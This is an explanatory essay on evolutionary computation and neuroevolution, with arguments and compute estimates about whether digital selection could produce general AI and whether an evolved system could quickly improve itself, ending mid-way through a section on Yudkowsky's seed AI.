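# Evolving artificial intelligence: what selection on digital populations can and cannot achieve

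## How selection on a digital population works

Evolutionary computation is a branch of computer science that uses selection and random change to build programs, designs and neural networks. A computer scores each candidate solution in a set, deletes the poor ones and replaces them with altered copies of the good ones. After enough rounds, the set often contains a working solution that nobody wrote by hand. The idea is nearly as old as artificial intelligence. Lawrence Fogel used simulated evolution in 1960 to produce simple prediction machines, and John Holland introduced the genetic algorithm in the 1970s. When the candidates are neural networks, which are made of many simple units joined by connections with adjustable strengths (weights), the practice is called neuroevolution. Its current textbook is *Neuroevolution* (2025), by Risi, Tang, Ha and Miikkulainen.

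Natural selection produced human intelligence without a designer, so some researchers expect a digital version to produce general intelligence too. Others doubt that a system made this way could improve itself quickly. Both positions depend on assumptions about how digital selection works and what it needs to make any progress.

### The parts, and one generation

The candidates that exist at one time form the population. Each has a genotype, the stored description that the computer copies and varies, and a phenotype, the working system built from that description. For a neural network, the genotype might be a list of 500 numbers, and the phenotype would be the network that uses them as its weights. The computer mutates the list, then tests the network built from it. Anything the network learns during its test is lost unless the program writes it back into the list.

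Fitness is the score the algorithm uses to compare candidates. Selection is the rule for choosing parents based on those scores. A mutation operator makes a changed copy of a parent, most simply by adding random noise, and recombination (or crossover) mixes the genotypes of two parents. Through inheritance, an offspring starts as a copy of something that already worked, so gains can accumulate over many rounds.

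The textbook's *Introduction* describes one generation of a plain genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts with 100 sets of random weights for the same network. It runs the network with each set, records how well the network does the task, keeps the best 20 sets and deletes the other 80. To make a new set, it takes two survivors, copies each weight from one or the other at random, then changes one weight at random. It does this 80 times to bring the population back to 100, and the next generation can begin.

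Keeping a fixed top fraction is only one way to select. *The Basics*, a later chapter, also lists roulette-wheel selection, where a better score gives a higher chance of becoming a parent, and tournaments, where the fittest of a small random group becomes a parent. Harsh selection is fast but reduces variety, so the population soon crowds around a local optimum, a solution that is better than all similar ones but worse than some more distant one.

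Scores can also be noisy. In *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution*, the task is to make a simulated two-legged robot walk over randomly generated ground, which is sometimes easy. When a single trial decided each candidate's fitness, lucky candidates became parents, and the best result averaged about 220 to 230 points over 100 new trials. Averaging 16 trials per candidate raised the best result above 300 points, the threshold for solving the task, but required 16 times as much computation.

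### A string of 100 bits

The smallest useful example has a population of one, a random string of 100 zeros and ones whose fitness is the number of ones. At each step, the program copies the string, flipping each bit with probability 1/100. If the copy has at least as many ones as the original, it replaces the original; otherwise the program discards it. The process repeats until all 100 bits are ones.

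For a string of length n and a flip probability of 1/n, Carvalho Pinto and Doerr (2018), in *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms*, give the expected number of tests as roughly

e·n·ln n − 1.89n + 1.36 ln n + 0.6.

With n = 100 this comes to 1,252 − 189 + 6 + 1, or about 1,070 tests. There are 2^100 possible strings, about 1.3 × 10^30, so the search tests about one string in 10^27 before it succeeds. Earlier researchers had found the leading terms with an incomplete proof, and Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues (2014) made the proof rigorous in *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm*.

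Suppose k bits are still wrong. A copy improves if it flips one of those k bits and leaves the other 99 unchanged, which happens with probability k × 1/100 × 0.99^99, or about 0.0037k. At the start, when about 50 bits are wrong, more than one copy in six improves. When only one wrong bit remains, one copy in 270 does, so the last bit takes about a quarter of the whole run. Kötzing (2024), in *Theory of Stochastic Drift*, compares searches of this sort to collecting coupons, where someone who already owns 90 per cent of the set gets a new one in only one draw out of ten. Progress slows towards the end but never stops, because every correct bit raises the score and selection keeps it.

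Suppose the scoring changes so that the perfect string gets 1 and every other string gets 0. Theorists call this function the needle in a haystack, and *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms* (2017) describes it as a huge plateau with one optimal point. A string with 99 ones scores no better than a string with none. Every imperfect copy is therefore "at least as good" as its imperfect parent, so the algorithm accepts them all and moves at random. *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (Doerr, 2020) cites an earlier analysis in which the expected time is about 1.58 × 2^n tests for a string of n bits, or about 2 × 10^30 tests for 100 bits.

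This is worse than using no selection. Testing the strings in random order without repeats would take around 6 × 10^29 tests on average, half the number of strings. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018) gives a theorem that no method can beat that average. The evolutionary algorithm takes about three times as long, partly because it revisits strings and partly because about 37 per cent of its copies are unchanged, so testing them is wasted effort.

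Between these extremes, the speed of the search depends on how much credit partial progress earns and whether that credit leads toward the goal. Suppose the score is the number of ones before the first zero, so that a correct bit earns nothing until every bit to its left is correct. The formula that Carvalho Pinto and Doerr quote for this case gives about 8,600 tests, eight times the original figure but still trivial for a computer. A misleading score is far worse than one that gives no guidance. If fitness counts the ones but the string of 100 zeros has the highest score, selection leads to the string of 100 ones. A copy can then escape only by flipping all 100 bits at once, which has a 1 in 10^200 chance.

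So selection needs a score that rewards partial success in a way that leads towards the goal. The 100-bit example makes the method look easier to use than it is, because whoever wrote the scoring rule already knew the answer. In a real application nobody knows the answer, so the designer has to find something measurable that rises as candidates get closer to what is wanted, such as the distance a robot walks before it falls.

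Hwang and colleagues point out that a population of one is a hill-climber with random steps, and larger populations can do things that it can't. They cite an artificial problem on which mutation alone needs exponential time, while mutation with recombination needs only polynomial time. The gain is much smaller for the more natural problem of finding the shortest paths between all pairs of n points in a network, where recombination reduces the time from the order of n^4 to at most the order of n^3 log n.

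### What can evolve

Fixed-size weight lists are the simplest case. A person chooses the network's wiring, and the algorithm searches for the weights. Evolution strategies, which nudge one set of weights towards the random perturbations that scored well, also use these lists. Mutation works on them without trouble, but recombination can fail, as Stanley and Miikkulainen show in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (2002). Suppose three hidden units, the ones between input and output, do jobs A, B and C. The network works equally well with the units in any of the six possible orders. But crossing a parent ordered A, B, C with an equally good one ordered C, B, A can produce C, B, C, a broken network with no unit for job A.

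A neural network's wiring can evolve as well. Stanley and Miikkulainen's NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies (NEAT) stores a network as a list of connection genes, each of which records the two units it joins, its weight and whether it is switched on. Mutation can add a connection or split an existing one by putting a new unit in the middle. The connection into the new unit gets a weight of 1 and the connection out of it gets the old weight, so the network's behaviour changes only slightly at first.

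NEAT makes recombination work by giving every new gene a serial number, which offspring inherit unchanged. These historical markings identify which genes in two differently shaped parents have the same origin. The algorithm lines up the matching genes and takes each from a randomly chosen parent, while genes without a match come from the fitter parent.

Then there is the problem that a new unit usually lowers the score until its weights have had some generations to adjust, by which time ordinary selection would have removed it. NEAT therefore sorts the population into species and lets networks compete mainly with their own kind. The distance between two networks is

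δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W,

where E and D count the genes without a partner (E those newer than anything in the other parent, D the rest), W is the average weight difference in the shared genes, N is the number of genes in the larger genotype, and the three constants set the balance. Networks within a threshold distance of a species' representative join that species. Each member's fitness is then divided by the size of its species, which keeps any one design from taking over.

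Every NEAT run starts with networks that have no hidden units, and units added later persist only if they prove useful. Stanley and Miikkulainen tested this on XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and which no network can compute without a hidden unit. They scored each network by adding up its errors on the four possible inputs, subtracting the sum from 4 and squaring the result, so partly correct networks received partial credit. With a population of 150, NEAT solved the task in all 100 runs, after 32 generations and 4,755 networks on average. The solutions had an average of 2.35 hidden units, although one would have been enough. XOR is a simple problem, but NEAT also solved the hard task of balancing two poles on a moving cart, five times faster than the best rival method that kept its wiring fixed.

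NEAT's genotype lists every connection, which limits the size of the networks it can handle. According to *Indirect encodings*, another chapter of the textbook, people have mostly used NEAT for networks of up to a few thousand connections. The human genome has about 24,000 genes but specifies a brain with trillions of connections, so it can't describe them one by one. In an indirect encoding, the genotype similarly holds a short description or a set of growth rules, which the computer expands into something much larger. Evolution can then discover how to control one leg of a four-legged robot and reuse the solution for the others, instead of having to discover it four times, as it would with a direct encoding.

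In cellular encoding, one of the older schemes, the genotype is a small program of instructions for cell division. The network starts as a single unit, and each instruction splits a unit, changes a connection or ends that branch. In the chapter's example, eight steps produce a network that computes XOR. Adding an instruction to restart from the top lets the same description grow networks that check whether the number of ones in a longer input is odd or even.

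HyperNEAT uses geometry instead of growth. Each unit in the large network gets a position in space. The genotype is a second, small network that takes the coordinates of any two units and outputs the weight of the connection between them, and the computer queries it for every pair. Gauci and Stanley (2010), in *Autonomous Evolution of Topographic Regularities in Artificial Neural Networks*, tried this on checkers, where a piece moves by the same rules wherever it stands. With a direct encoding, the response to the same threat must evolve separately for each square, but a function of relative position can cover the whole board. Among their winning players, those that did best against unfamiliar opponents had smoother patterns of connection. But small changes to a compact description can have large effects, and Stanley and Miikkulainen had avoided indirect encoding in NEAT because it can bias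 the search in ways that are hard to predict.

Whole programs can be genotypes too. Genetic programming represents a program as a tree, with operations at the branching points and values at the tips, and makes offspring by replacing a branch of one parent with a branch of another. Each operation has to accept whatever any other operation returns, or most offspring would fail to run. In Avida, a digital world, the programs copy themselves. Random edits are much more likely to break ordinary source code than these programs, which is a large part of the reason for using a language model as the mutation operator.

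Finally, the genotype can be the code of an agent, a program that carries out tasks over many steps. In all the cases above, except for Avida's copying, the machinery that varies, tests and selects is outside the population and stays the same while the candidates change. A self-modifying agent proposes edits to its own program. A test compares the edited version with the old one, and a version that passes can propose the next edit. A network whose weights change in training isn't self-modifying in this sense, because the training rule is outside the network. The part of the system that proposes changes is the improver. When edits change the improver itself, one good change can make further good changes easier to find. This possibility is called recursive self-improvement.

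### Gradient training, for contrast

Most modern neural networks are trained using gradients instead of selection. The designer defines an error, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones and that must vary smoothly with the weights. An algorithm called backpropagation works backwards through the network to calculate how much a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the error. These slopes together are the gradient. The training program moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats with new examples. Each backward pass gives a slope for every weight, of which a large network has billions, whereas a test in an evolutionary algorithm gives only one score for the whole network. The difference shows even on a small task. In a single-run comparison on recognising handwritten digits, the textbook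 reports 98.9 per cent accuracy for gradient training, 98.1 for the best evolutionary method and 82.4 for a simple genetic algorithm. But selection doesn't need slopes, so it can work on wiring, on program code, or on a task where the only feedback is a win or a loss at the end. Neither process makes progress on the needle-in-a-haystack problem, where all the wrong answers score the same and there is no slope to follow.

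### What "accelerated" means

Evolution in a computer is faster than evolution in nature in the sense that its generations are shorter. A human generation lasts about 25 years. The bacterium *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes in good conditions, which makes some 26,000 generations a year. A program that runs one generation per second completes 31.5 million in a year. At those rates, the same number of generations would take humans almost 800 million years and *E. coli* about 1,200 years.

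Testing candidates takes up nearly all the time in a digital generation, so the speed advantage over natural evolution depends on how long each test takes. Scoring a bit string takes well under a microsecond. If each candidate has to drive a physical robot or train a network for an hour, the rate drops to fewer than 9,000 generations a year, a third of the bacterium's. Adding computers allows more candidates to be tested at once, but it doesn't shorten each test, and each generation needs the results of the last. Natural populations are also very large, so counting only generations leaves out much of nature's search.

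Running generations faster does not make each one more productive. At a billion tests per second, finding a target string of 100 bits takes about a microsecond if every correct bit earns credit, but around 60 trillion years if only the perfect string does.

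## The view that selection can build intelligence because it already has

The hope of evolving a general intelligence on a computer starts from natural selection's one success, the human mind. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a philosophical study of machines more intelligent than humans, sets the reasoning out in steps:

1. Evolution produced intelligence at the human level.
2. If evolution could do that, people can produce AI before long.
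3. So there will be AI before long, unless something stops people from using the ability.

"AI" here means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" means within centuries. Wars, bans or lack of interest could prevent this. The argument for step 2 is that evolution worked without intelligence or foresight. People have both, so they should be able to reach the same result much faster.

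Chalmers lists several ways to resist the argument. Evolution might have had supernatural help, or needed a history too complex for anyone to copy or an enormous amount of luck. To isolate these doubts, Chalmers adds the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. Step 2 then becomes much harder to deny, because a mechanical process without extraordinary luck is the kind of process engineers can match. But the doubt about luck now applies to step 1, and the existence of humans can't settle it.

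### Feasible by some route, or by this one

The argument leaves open how people will build AI. Chalmers lists artificial evolution as one possibility alongside brain emulation, direct programming and machine learning, and thinks only direct programming is unlikely to succeed. The roboticist Hans Moravec had earlier compared the situation to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavy things could fly before anyone built an aircraft, although the aircraft that followed did not flap their wings.

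Shulman and Bostrom (2012) split this reasoning into two arguments in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* The "argument from problem difficulty" is that a blind process produced intelligence, so producing it can't be extremely hard, and engineers will succeed by some method. The "argument from evolutionary algorithms" is that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat the relevant part of natural selection, and that repeating it will give a similar result.

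Both arguments assume that intelligence was "non-hard" for evolution to produce. The argument from problem difficulty also assumes that engineers can produce anything evolution could produce without great luck. Shulman and Bostrom point out that evidence for this second assumption must come from elsewhere, such as the record of engineering. Someone with enough confidence in engineers would not need the evolutionary argument. The argument from evolutionary algorithms doesn't depend on that confidence, but it requires an estimate of the computing power involved. If gradient training alone produced a human-level system, Chalmers's conclusion would be true, but it would still be an open question whether digital selection could have produced such a system.

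### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

The computer scientist Jeff Clune's plan in *AI-GAs* (2019) relies on the same precedent. He first describes the approach most researchers take, which he calls manual. They discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time (kinds of memory, attention, ways to explore) and assume that somebody will later assemble them. His partial list has dozens of blocks. The blocks interact in ways that are hard to predict, and he thinks combining them might take an effort like the Apollo programme.

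The alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, which learns as much of the design as possible. Clune gives two main reasons to expect this to work. The first is the history of machine learning. In computer vision, people first wrote the whole system by hand, then designed only the visual features and let a program learn to use them, and from about 2012 let the program learn everything. The fully learned systems outperformed the earlier ones. The second reason is that Darwinian evolution has already produced intelligence, which makes this the only approach "that we are certain can work".

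An AI-GA needs what Clune calls three pillars:

- **Learned architectures.** An algorithm searches for the network's wiring. By 2019 such searches had already beaten human designs on two heavily studied image-recognition benchmarks.
- **Learned learning algorithms.** An outer process, running over many tasks, produces a network that is good at learning new ones. It might find starting weights from which ordinary training is very quick, or a network whose own internal activity does the learning. Evolution did something similar when it produced brains that learn within a lifetime.
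- **Generated environments.** An algorithm invents the tasks, and puts them in an order that takes a learner from helpless to generally capable. Clune considers this the hardest pillar and the least studied.

The difficulty with the third is deciding what to reward. Rewarding intelligence directly fails for the same reason that search fails on a needle-in-a-haystack problem. Clune borrows the example of trying to breed intelligence from bacteria by selecting those that do best on IQ tests. Every bacterium scores the same, so selection has no basis for favoring any of them. A measurable target can also mislead. Rewarding faster and faster stoves would not have led to the microwave oven, because its technology came from radar.

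Clune prefers open-ended search, which aims to keep producing new and useful forms instead of converging on one goal. In nature, each solution creates new problems. Cheetahs can live by hunting gazelles, for example, and microbes can live inside cheetahs. A program that Clune worked on, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET), imitates this with simulated robots on obstacle courses. When a robot does well enough on its course, POET copies the course with a small change. It keeps the new course only if it is neither too hard for all the robots nor too easy for any of them, and starts it with a copy of the robot that does best there. A better robot that learned on another course can thus replace one that is stuck. POET can only vary features such as hills, gaps and tree stumps, so it can never generate a problem in chess or mathematics. Clune wants encodings that could express any learning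 environment.

Clune insists that AI-GAs are not "an evolutionary approach", because the outer process could use gradients instead of selection, as it does in some of his own work. He also worries that machine-learning researchers, many of whom have written off evolutionary methods, would dismiss the idea if it were called evolutionary. He thinks an AI-GA is more likely than the manual approach to produce general AI first, but with high uncertainty.

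The precedent gives this plan less support than Clune's word "certain" suggests. The process that worked was natural evolution in full, on the scale of a planet. Clune says that it took "unfathomable amounts of computation" and that an AI-GA must keep the essential ingredients while using far less. As he also says, nobody knows which ingredients are essential. Leaving one out reduces the computation needed, but it also makes the search less like natural evolution, so the precedent supports it less.

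### Whether superhuman AI has to be open-ended

Clune presents open-ended search as a promising way to reach general AI. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind go further in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). They define open-endedness precisely and argue that any superhuman AI must have it.

Imagine an observer who watches a system produce a sequence of things, such as designs, theorems or game strategies, and who tries to predict the later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items, and let E stand for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

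- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later item T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: for every T, and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Novelty means that something harder to predict is always coming, and learnability means that seeing more of the past always helps to predict what comes next. A television showing static fails on novelty, because once the observer has learned its statistics there is nothing left to learn. A television that keeps switching to a random channel fails on learnability, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

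Hughes and colleagues argue that a superhuman AI must do things no human can match, including making discoveries. They say a language model trained on a fixed collection of human data can't keep surprising an observer who has learned that collection. To keep making discoveries, in their view, a system must produce its own conjectures, test them against evidence and learn from the results, as scientists do. They admit that a sufficient dataset could exist in principle, but doubt that anyone could collect it efficiently in advance, because what counts as new depends on what the system has already found.

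This is a better argument against relying on fixed data than for using selection. Evolutionary algorithms are only one of the four routes that Hughes and colleagues propose. The others are reinforcement learning (training by reward), self-improvement and the automatic generation of tasks. Their first example of an open-ended system is AlphaGo, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. They also accept that the argument doesn't apply to a model if its makers keep retraining it on new data, or if it works on material supplied while it runs and something outside it checks the results. For the evolutionary route, they suggest that a language model could both write the variants and judge which are interesting.

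The word "essential" is also open to doubt. A system could surpass people at every task and then stop improving. It would be superhuman, but by this definition it would soon stop being open-ended. Clune distinguishes the two ideas, noting that an AI-GA could halt once it had produced general AI, and that an open-ended algorithm could produce new music forever without becoming generally intelligent.

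### Observers always find that intelligence evolved

The argument so far depends on the assumption that human evolution shows that intelligence is reasonably easy to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom test this assumption with two hypotheses. The first, "Non-hard Intelligence", is that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and that evolution follows it on most planets with life. The second, "Hard Intelligence", is that there is no such path, and that human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, through extraordinary luck.

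Whether or not Hard Intelligence is true, every evolved civilisation will find that evolution produced it, and no one will exist to observe the planets where evolution failed to produce intelligence. This is an observation selection effect, in which the conditions for making an observation limit what anyone can observe. If Hard Intelligence is true, engineers who reran evolution once on a computer would almost certainly not produce intelligence.

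How much we can infer from our own existence depends on a disputed question in probability theory, and Shulman and Bostrom use a thought experiment to compare two answers. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of some class of observers, here the people God actually created. Waking up gives you no evidence about the coin, since everyone wakes up either way, so heads and tails stay equally likely. If you then learn that your room number is 10 or lower, the probability of heads rises to 1/(1 + 0.01), or 100/101, because that discovery was certain given heads and had a 1 in 100 chance given tails.

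Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers. On waking, you consider tails a hundred times as likely as heads, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. Learning that your room number is low then brings you back to exactly even odds.

Applied to evolution, the two rules disagree enormously. If the class is evolved intelligent beings, SSA gives no reason to prefer either hypothesis, because all such beings find that they evolved. SIA favours Non-hard Intelligence by a factor of 10^1000, since that hypothesis predicts so many more observers like us. Someone who follows SIA should hold to this even if all the biological evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one. (SIA doesn't favour the very easiest hypotheses. If intelligence usually appeared quickly, few observers would find themselves on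 a planet that took 4.5 billion years to produce it.)

So SIA all but guarantees the premise that both evolutionary arguments share, but with almost no biological evidence. It also implies that anyone who assigns any probability above zero to a world with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it, which many people take as a reason to reject SIA. Philosophers have not settled the matter. Under SSA, the premise needs evidence that the selection effect can't have produced.

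### What other species and the timing add

Other intelligent animals provide some evidence about how likely intelligence was to evolve. Observers will always find that intelligence evolved in their own lineage, however unlikely that was, but nothing guarantees that they will find similar steps in other branches of life. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses went on to evolve large nervous systems, memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and ravens, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools and deceive one another about hidden food. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools. If complex learning had required a one-in-a-trillion accident, it would be very unlikely to have appeared several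 times on one planet.

Shulman and Bostrom add several cautions. An octopus brain may work in a way that can't lead to greater intelligence, just as chess programs beat people at chess but don't generalise. All these animals also inherited things from their common ancestor, including nervous systems, which Shulman and Bostrom say evolved only once, and comparing the animals can't show whether that inheritance was lucky. Eyes, for example, evolved in many lineages, but all of them use the same family of light-sensitive proteins, which the common ancestor already had. And no other species has reached the human level, which may mean that the last stretch is hard, or only that the first species to get there prevents others from following.

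Some of the evidence from timing counts against the optimists. Intelligence took more than four billion years to appear on Earth, which will probably stay habitable for about another billion. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that this late arrival suggests most planets run out of time before intelligence evolves. There is no obvious reason why the time intelligence typically needs should be close to the lifetime of a planet, so it is probably either much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, we should expect to have arrived early, so it is probably much longer. This conclusion depends on how widely one spreads the initial guesses about the time needed, but not on any detail of biology.

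The same model limits how many unlikely steps evolution could have needed. Suppose evolution had to complete n "hard steps" in order, each of which would normally take longer than the planet lasts. The chance of finishing all n within a time t is proportional to t^n. Among planets that succeed within 5.5 billion years, the share that do so with at least 1.1 billion years to spare is (4.4/5.5)^n, or 0.8^n. With seven steps this is 21 per cent, the figure that Shulman and Bostrom quote from the economist Robin Hanson. With a hundred steps it would be about one in five billion. So the fact that we evolved with about a billion years to spare is consistent with a few hard steps but practically rules out hundreds. By similar reasoning, it is likely that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

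But the model limits the number of hard steps, not how hard each one was. In Hanson's example, a burglar has one hour to pick five locks, and we hear only about burglars who succeed. Even if one lock normally takes a million years to pick, the successful burglars open it in about 0.2 to 0.3 hours on average. Similarly, the timing would not reveal a single step with odds of one in 10^1000.

For an engineer, it matters most where such an improbable step would lie. If it was the origin of life or of complex cells, a programmer can ignore it, because computers don't need cells. Octopuses and crows are evidence against such a step between the first nervous systems and fairly clever animals, and that stretch is a large part of what a designer would have to reproduce. The step could still be the origin of the nervous system itself, or lie somewhere between crow-level and human intelligence. Shulman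 and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument under SSA without destroying it, and that seems right.

### What it would cost to run evolution again

Even if intelligence was not hard to evolve, repeating its evolution on a computer would still require enough computing power. Researchers measure the computation required in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

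Shulman and Bostrom count only the period since nervous systems appeared, and only the work of simulating neurons. Their inputs are:

- 10^19 insects with 10^5 neurons each, about as many as a fruit fly has, which makes 10^24 neurons;
- ten times that to cover all other animals, so 10^25 neurons alive at any moment;
- between about 1 and 10^10 operations per second for each neuron, depending on how much detail the simulation needs;
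- a billion years of evolution, compressed into a one-year run, so everything goes 10^9 times faster.

Multiplying these figures gives 10^34 to 10^44 operations per second. Shulman and Bostrom print 10^31 to 10^44, so their lower figure is a thousand times smaller than their own inputs imply. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so a year-long run would take 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 operations. The fastest supercomputer in 2012 performed 10^16 operations per second, and Shulman and Bostrom judged that even another century of steady hardware progress would not close the gap.

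The best-known later estimate is from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a draft report that tried to predict when AI would transform the economy. It made several estimates, based on biology, of the computation needed to train such a system. For the "evolution anchor", Cotra assumed that human methods would be about as efficient as natural selection. She supposed that our average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode worm and that 10^21 of them were alive at a time, together performing 10^25 operations per second. Over a billion years, rounded to 10^16 seconds, this comes to 10^41 operations. This was the highest of the estimates. The others had medians between 10^27, for the computation in one human childhood and youth, and 10^38, and Cotra put most weight on those that scaled up existing neural networks.

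*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* bases its estimate on energy instead of neurons. It calculates how many operations the energy that reached the Earth from the Sun could have powered at the efficiency of living tissue, and suggests an upper bound of 1.8 × 10^40.

For comparison, in 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, listed the training run of the language model Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 operations.

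| Estimate | Total operations | Multiple of the largest known run |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, lower figure as printed | 3 × 10^38 | 6 × 10^11 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, lowest inputs multiplied out | 3 × 10^41 | 6 × 10^14 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, highest inputs | 3 × 10^51 | 6 × 10^24 |
| Cotra | 10^41 | 2 × 10^14 |
| *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor* | 1.8 × 10^40 | 4 × 10^13 |

Developers often keep such figures secret, so larger runs may exist, but data centre capacity limits their size. Lee (2025) estimated that the largest data centre could do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs a month, and expected that number to more than double by the end of 2026. GPT-4, released in 2023, took somewhat more than 10^25 operations to train. A data centre of that size doing nothing else for a year could perform roughly 10^28 operations, which is still ten trillion times fewer than Cotra's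 figure.

The computation used in training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Today's hardware can't sustain that growth for the roughly twenty years it would take a run to reach 10^41 operations. The largest data centre on Epoch AI's list draws about 1.1 gigawatts, and ten trillion data centres that size would need some 60,000 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Without a huge improvement in chips, the evolutionary route is practical only if a designer can leave out most of natural evolution.

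### What a designer could leave out

A simulation of evolution can safely leave out the chemistry by which cells get their energy, because computers run on electricity. It also doesn't need to include the 10^30 or so bacteria and similar microbes. But the estimates by Shulman and Bostrom and by Cotra already exclude both because they count only neurons, so these omissions don't lower those estimates further.

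Evolution had other inefficiencies that are real but hard to measure. Natural selection was not directed toward intelligence, and much of it acted on other traits, such as those involved in the contest between parasites and immune systems. It often worked against intelligence, because large brains use energy and take a long time to mature. The same fatal mutations kept recurring, and populations got stuck in local optima. Shulman and Bostrom expect a designer to avoid much of this waste, for instance by setting a series of gradually harder tests. A test might also need far fewer operations than simulating an animal's brain for its whole life.

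Replaying evolution could also take more computation than estimates based on brain activity suggest. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, objects that these estimates leave out the world in which the animals lived, which a computer would have to simulate. The extra computation may be small if simple games are enough, but it could be many times that of the brains if evolving intelligence takes something close to real physics. Robots in the real world would avoid the simulation, but they would evolve at real-world speed, and Shulman and Bostrom think that important stages might then take millions of years. More computation would also be needed if human-level intelligence arose on Earth by luck. For example, if only one in a million planets with nervous systems goes on to produce it, a faithful replay would need about a million attempts.

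Shulman and Bostrom say a designer might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) overall. Starting from Cotra's 10^41 operations, a reduction of 5 leaves a search two billion times larger than Grok 4's training run. A reduction of 10 leaves one 20,000 times larger, which a few more years of rapid growth might bring within reach. A reduction of 25 leaves 10^16 operations, or a few minutes' work for one modern graphics card. Researchers have run many evolutionary searches bigger than that without producing a general intelligence, so no method they have tried achieves nearly that large a reduction from Cotra's figure. Starting from the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range, though, the same reduction would leave 3 × 10^26 operations, slightly less than Grok 4 used.

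## The view that an evolved system could not quickly improve itself

Suppose somebody does find a cheap enough way to evolve a generally intelligent program. Many people would expect it to start redesigning itself and soon become far more intelligent. The argument against this has four premises:

1. Selection keeps whatever scores well and records no reason why it works.
2. The result is therefore a tangle that neither its makers nor the system itself can read.
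3. To improve itself fast, a system must be able to predict what a change to its own workings would do.
4. Nothing in selection supplies that ability.

So even an intelligent evolved system would have no clear way to improve itself quickly. It might know a great deal of physics but as little about its own program as most people know about their neurons.

Premise 1 roughly describes how the algorithms work. When a NEAT mutation adds a unit and the score rises, the computer stores the new genes and the score, but nothing about why the unit helped. The other three premises are empirical. The "therefore" in premise 2 does not follow, because a design that nobody reasoned about can still be simple. The networks that NEAT evolved for XOR are so small that a person can work out by hand what each unit does. Larger evolved systems may well be tangled, but that needs evidence, as does the claim that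 fast self-improvement depends on prediction.

### What selection leaves behind

The best material for the argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who doesn't accept its conclusion. His *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) treats natural selection as the limiting case of design by trial and error, in which the designer has no intelligence. Mutation alters the genotype at its lowest level, one small piece at a time, and recombination is random. Selection tests only the whole organism, and only against conditions that have already occurred. A human engineer can test a single part, work out why it failed and plan for conditions that haven't arisen yet.

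Yudkowsky writes that "evolution never refactors its code". To refactor a program is to reorganise it without changing what it does. His example is the genetic code. Cells read DNA in groups of three letters, and the 64 possible groups specify only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so some are redundant. Assigning a new amino acid to a redundant group would widen the range of possible proteins. But it would also alter every existing protein whose gene uses that group, which would be disastrous unless millions of other mutations happened at the same moment. Selection finds a thousand changes that each help alone far more easily than two changes that help together but do harm separately.

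Yudkowsky therefore expects an evolved mind to contain a huge number of small optimisations but to be poorly organised overall. He also expects its older parts to fit badly with deliberate thought, which evolved last. This supports premise 2, but it is a prediction from theory, and the human brain is its only example. He also mentions an opposing tendency for selection to produce organisms whose genes are unusually easy to vary in useful ways.

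Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls natural selection "slow, stupid, and blind" and estimates how slow it is. If a mutation raises fitness by a fraction s in a population of N, it has a chance of about 2s of spreading to everyone, which takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has a 94 per cent chance of dying out, and if it does spread to everyone, it takes about 875 generations. He asks the reader to imagine car engines developing under similar rules since the Model T, with each 2 per cent improvement having a 4 per cent chance of spreading and taking a thousand generations to do so.

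The slowness mostly disappears on a computer, which can run 875 generations in 15 minutes. Digital selection is also usually stronger. In a genetic algorithm that keeps the best 20 of 100 candidates, a mutation that always puts its carriers in the top 20 can spread to the whole population in about three generations.

"Stupid" and "blind" still apply, and the argument depends on those two descriptions. Yudkowsky gives the example of the freely rotating wheel, which is very efficient but has evolved only a handful of times, because few of the intermediate forms leading to it are useful. An engineer can imagine the finished wheel and build towards it.

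### Seed AI

In 2002, Yudkowsky proposed a seed AI as an alternative, "an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Programmers would build a crude but complete mind and give it access to its own code. As it became more capable, it would take over more of the work of improving itself.

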